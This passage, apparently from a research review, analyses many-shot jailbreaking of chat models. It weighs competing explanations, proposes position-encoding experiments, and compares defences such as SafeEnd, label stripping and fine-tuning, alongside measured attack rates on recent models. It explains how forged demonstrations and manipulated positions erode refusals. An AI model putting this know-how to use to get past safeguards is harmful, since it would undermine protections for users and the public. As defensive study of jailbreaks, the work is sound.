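Researchers have run such experiments on models' abilities. Du and colleagues put padding between a problem and its question and masked it so that the model could not attend to it, but still counted its tokens when numbering positions. With 30,000 masked tokens, the two open models they tested still lost at least 7.9% of their accuracy. Accuracy also fell when the problem came after the padding, directly before the question, so the distance between the two cannot be the only cause of the losses.

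Liu repeated the hidden-padding test by deleting the padding and increasing the later position numbers by the same amount. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 11 to 18 percentage points on MMLU at 30,000 positions. Liu argues that a large empty gap never occurs in training, so the model may be reacting to the gap itself. In a smaller test with about 4,000 positions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 3.6 points lower with neutral text hidden than with the same text visible. An experiment on refusals would also need to compare hidden text with visible text, because a model that stops refusing after an empty gap might still refuse after 30,000 tokens of ordinary prose.

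The closest published experiment with a safety outcome concerns an image generator. *SafeRoPE* (2026) reports that randomly changing the position numbers of the text prompt made the generator produce much less unsafe content. The changes appear to have weakened the link between unsafe words and the image. Position numbers can therefore affect whether a model carries out a harmful request, but the generator in this experiment was not refusing anything.

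No published study appears to have changed the position numbers in a chat model and measured refusals. The experiment would need two versions, each with a short harmful request and a gap in the position numbers. The first would put the gap between the request and the reply, to test the effect of the distance between them. The second would put it between the opening tokens and the request, which keeps the request and reply together but far from the start. Shifting the whole prompt would test nothing under rotary encoding, because the distances between tokens would stay the same. Running harmless questions with the same gaps would show how much general ability the model had lost.

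The same technique could be used to test a many-shot attack without late positions. Rotary encoding rotates the stored keys but not the values, so researchers can move stored text to new positions by rotating its keys further, as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) does for another purpose. They could give all the demonstrations the same small range of position numbers, which would put the final request a few hundred positions from the start. If the attack still worked, late positions would not be necessary for it. If it failed, the researchers would have to check that the model could still learn a harmless task from examples numbered this way.

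## What defences show about the cause

Every defence against many-shot jailbreaking changes something about the prompt or the model, so its results are also evidence about the mechanism. Some defences change too much to be informative. Capping the context window, which Anil and colleagues call the simplest complete fix, would stop the attack under any explanation, because it removes demonstrations, tokens and late positions all at once. Others are more selective, and the explanations disagree about them:

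| Defence | In-context learning predicts | Dilution predicts | Positional shift predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples before the attack | Small effect if the harmful demonstrations far outnumber them | Little effect | No effect |
| Reminder after the request | Large effect only if it changes or interrupts the pattern | Large effect if the reminder draws attention | No effect |
| Refusal example after the request | Larger effect than the same example earlier, if recent examples count more | Large effect | No effect |
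| Standard speaker labels removed from the demonstrations | Large effect if the model learns from what the assistant did | Little effect | No effect |
| Fine-tuning on attacks that end in a refusal | Works, perhaps at a cost to harmless learning | Works if it raises attention to the request | Works up to the trained length |

### Refusals before the attack and warnings around it

Anil and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on Claude 2.0, using attacks with 8 to 205 demonstrations. The first change added 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, to the start of the prompt and lowered the success rate of the 205-shot attack from 61% to 54%. The second added a warning paragraph at the start and a one-sentence reminder after the final request, and lowered the rate to 2%.

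(The paper's main text says these rates are for deception requests, while an appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, since Claude 2.0's undefended average over the four categories was 59% at this length, compared with 73% for deception.)

The weak effect of the refusals is not very surprising. If each of the 20 refusals cancelled one harmful demonstration, the 205-shot attack would work like a 185-shot attack. The attack's average success rate against Claude 2.0 rose from 46% at 128 demonstrations to 59% at 205, so removing 20 demonstrations should lower it by about 3 percentage points. The measured drop was 7 points, and each rate has a sampling error of about 3 points.

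The same calculation is less accurate for short attacks. With 32 harmful demonstrations, 20 refusals should leave the equivalent of 12 harmful demonstrations and cut the success rate from about 11% to about 1%. But Anil and colleagues describe the reduction as minor at every length they tested. They don't report the figures for shorter attacks, so the size of the discrepancy is unclear.

A Bayesian learner could give refusals less weight than compliant answers. In the earlier example, a harmful assistant complied with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.0008, so one compliant answer multiplied the odds of the harmful assistant by 1,000. A refusal has a probability of 0.2 under the harmful assistant and 0.9992 under the safe one, so it divides those odds by only about 5. It would take more than four refusals to offset one compliant answer, and 20 refusals would offset fewer than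 five compliant answers. This depends heavily on the harmful assistant sometimes refusing, because if it never did, a single refusal would rule it out.

The warnings are harder to explain as evidence, because they contain no examples of the assistant's behaviour. Anil and colleagues never tested the two warnings separately, so the opening one may have contributed to the effect. The closing warning is the more likely cause, since the refusals were also placed at the start and had little effect.

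Dilution by token count alone doesn't explain why such a short reminder works. The reminder has about 15 tokens, and the longest attacks had nearly 70,000. If all tokens had equal attention scores, the reminder would receive about 0.02% of the attention. Its tokens must therefore receive far more attention than average, either because they are recent or because they form an instruction.

Closeness to the reply can't be enough on its own to trigger a refusal, because the harmful request is next to the reply in the undefended attack and the model still complies. The reminder adds an instruction to check the request against the model's principles, which could strengthen a weakened refusal signal. It could also interrupt the pattern the model has learned, because none of the earlier questions came with a reminder. A neutral sentence of the same length in the same place would help separate these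 effects, but the paper doesn't report testing one. It also leaves open whether the warnings made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless requests more often.

### The same refusal in three places

Chen and colleagues provide a better test of position. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds a single short exchange in which a user asks a harmful question and the assistant refuses. They normally place it after the final request. On Llama 3.1 8B they also tried it at the start of the prompt and in the middle of the demonstrations. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

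| Requests from | No defence | Refusal at the start | In the middle | After the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.5 | 58.0 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| AdvBench | 74.8 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 4.5 |

(AdvBench is another public set of harmful requests.)

The added text is identical in all three places, so neither its content nor its length can explain the differences. Position also matters more than the number of refusals. Chen and colleagues tested an existing defence that inserts ten refusals into the prompt, and the HarmBench rate fell only to 55.0%.

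These results contradict the plain Bayesian model, in which order makes no difference. They fit a form of in-context learning that gives recent examples more weight, as Dai and Patel's results on Gemma suggest. Recency could account for the 15-point difference between the start and the middle on HarmBench.

The much larger drop at the end may have a second cause. When the refusal comes after the request, the request is no longer next to the reply or the last question in the prompt. Placing the refusal just before the request would keep the refusal recent without changing either of these things, but Chen and colleagues do not report that placement.

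Example refusals placed before the request can also work well if they closely match the attack. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested this on other kinds of jailbreak. Against one of them, generic refusal examples only lowered the average success rate across three models from 53.4% to 40.6%, and examples built for a different jailbreak did no better. Four examples of the model refusing the same kind of jailbreak brought the average below 10%.

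In-context learning could explain why a matched refusal works better than a generic one, because a model may apply what it learns from examples only to similar cases. Dilution offers no obvious reason for the difference. However, the prompts in these tests were much shorter than a many-shot attack, so even the first example came only a short distance before the request.

### Counter-update or fresh refusal signal

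SafeEnd's main results cover four models. The figures are success rates of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests, in percent:

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals inserted | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 34.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The paper labels these as results for 32 demonstrations, but its text gives the same undefended rates for Llama at 64 and Qwen at 256. The first column may therefore show each model's highest rate at any length, which would exaggerate the defence's benefit at 32 demonstrations. The defended rates are more consistent, staying at or below about 4% on both open models from 32 to 256 demonstrations.

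Chen and colleagues derived the defence from their theory that harmful demonstrations act like fine-tuning steps. On this view, the refusal example is a step in the opposite direction, and the two shifts in the request's activation add up:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

The equation can't be literally true of the request's own tokens, because text placed after them can't change their activations. It can only change how later tokens, including those in the reply, use those activations.

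The size of the updates is also a problem for the theory. It averages the updates from all the examples, so one refusal added to $N$ harmful demonstrations has a weight of $1/(N+1)$. To cancel the others, the refusal's update would have to be about $N$ times as large as a typical harmful one, or 256 times for the longest attacks. Chen and colleagues argue that refusals do produce unusually large updates, because safety training maps many different harmful requests to one narrow kind of reply, but they did not measure the size. A refusal at the start of the prompt should also produce a large update, but it lowered the success rate by less than 6 points.

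Dilution is a simpler explanation. If the demonstrations have weakened the refusal signal, a refusal right before the reply supplies a new one. The defence also worked on attacks with no long run of harmful demonstrations. SafeEnd cut the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, to zero on all four models. A general trigger for refusal would explain this more easily than an update that happens to cancel each attack's drift.

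In-context learning can also explain the result, since the model may just follow the latest example of how the assistant behaves. But it doesn't copy the refusal regardless of the request. With SafeEnd, Llama's score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. Its rates on two tests of needless refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%, and Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%.

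These small side effects suggest that the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after reading the refusal. But the harmless questions in those tests did not follow harmful demonstrations, and a model that has just read 256 harmful exchanges and a refusal might refuse any request. Ending the same attack with a harmless question would test this. If the model answered that question but refused the harmful request, it must still recognise harm after a many-shot attack, and the attack must work by stopping that recognition from leading to a refusal.

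### Removing the labels and retraining the model

Ackerman and Panickssery tested two other defences on Llama 3.1 8B, separately and together. The first is input cleaning, in which the company hosting the model strips the standard speaker labels from a user's text. An attacker then has to invent new labels. The second is the fine-tuning described earlier, on attacks that end in a suitable reply. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate replies to the longest attacks, averaged over two judge models:

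| Test | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

By this measure, fine-tuning alone left almost no room for improvement. The likelihood scores do show a small benefit from using both defences, which made the unwanted reply least likely on three of the four tests.

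The input-cleaning result is more informative. Input cleaning leaves the demonstrations' questions and answers, their order and nearly all of the prompt's length unchanged, so dilution and positional shift both predict that the attack should still work. But the attack almost stopped working on harmful questions. This supports the idea that the attack needs the prompt to show an assistant complying, at least for this model. On Claude 2.0, however, altered labels seemed to help the attacker.

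The insult results don't fully fit the suggestion that the small model couldn't understand the invented labels. After four demonstrations, it insulted the user about as often with invented labels (45.5%) as with standard ones (42%), so it could learn something from the invented ones. Invented labels may instead weaken what the model learns. A weak effect could be enough to change the tone of an answer the model would give anyway, but not enough to overcome a refusal.

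Fine-tuning doesn't distinguish the explanations as clearly. The model may have learned to ignore the forged assistant's example, or to pay more attention to the final request, much as safety training seems to have strengthened certain attention heads in classifiers. The second change should also make the model resist long harmless padding better than before, but Ackerman and Panickssery did not test this.

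One of their side experiments favours the first possibility. They normally trained the model only on its own final reply, but here they also trained it to predict the forged assistant's later replies, to sharpen the distinction between the forged speaker and the real one. The likelihood curves flattened markedly, so a model can apparently learn to predict a harmful pattern while keeping it out of its own answers. The researchers did not pursue the method because it might also teach the model to misbehave.

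### Whether harmless learning survives

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to resist the attack did not damage its ordinary in-context learning, as the odd-or-even task already showed. This suggests that the two do not depend on exactly the same process. In a test with 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that look harmful, the fine-tuned model refused fewer of the harmless prompts than the original model did and at least as many of the harmful ones. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that was not statistically significant.

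Fine-tuning had some drawbacks in long, harmless conversations. In direct comparisons, judge models preferred the original model's replies in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this preference to style, because the judges did not find more inappropriate replies from either version.

A defence can therefore block the attack while preserving harmless learning from examples, but this is weak evidence that the two use different mechanisms. A model could learn both in the same way and then block the harmful behaviour before it reaches the reply. The researchers also added a few number-sequence tasks to the training data that the model could solve only from examples, in order to protect this ability. The odd-or-even task is similar to these, so that practice may be why the model kept the skill.

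Other safety training can have larger side effects. Chen and colleagues also tested MUSE, which fine-tunes a model on safe behaviour in multi-turn conversations. It lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama from 63.5% to 25.0%, but raised the rate of needless refusals on one test from 9% to 28%.

### How exposed current models are

There is little public evidence about many-shot attacks on the newest models. No system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) from 2026 appears to report a many-shot test. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had put mitigations in place.

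In Chen and colleagues' tests, undefended success rates were about 10% to 12% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024 or 2025. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI found that many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in only 1.6% of attempts, pooled over a large survey of models (*100 AI Models against IICL attack*, 2026). That test used only five harmful requests. It reportedly covered all 100 model set-ups, but the number of attempts listed in the paper would cover only about 42.

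Results on GPT-5.4 are much worse. In *Posterior Reweighting*, the model complied with nearly half of the requests after 12 demonstrations. It also complied with about a tenth without any demonstrations, so that study's requests were probably easier to get answered. Together, the two studies are better evidence of how much the choice of requests matters than of any typical level of risk.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with six fixed methods of disguising a request, one of which adds a few examples. Together they succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Even if every success had come from the method with examples, it would have succeeded in only about 1% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Attacks that used the model's answers to search for a working prompt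 succeeded far more often, on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to the later Fable 5.1. The study included no many-shot attacks, so it shows only that short, fixed sets of examples rarely work on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

Averages can also hide weak areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on requests about biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Developers have focused on a few kinds of misuse, so a model can look robust in its system card and still fail on others.

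Low success rates on commercial systems are also poor evidence about the mechanism. The basic attack needs an interface that accepts forged conversation history, and Anil and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not offer one. A company may also screen or alter prompts before they reach the model. An attack that fails for either reason does not show how the model would have responded to the demonstrations.
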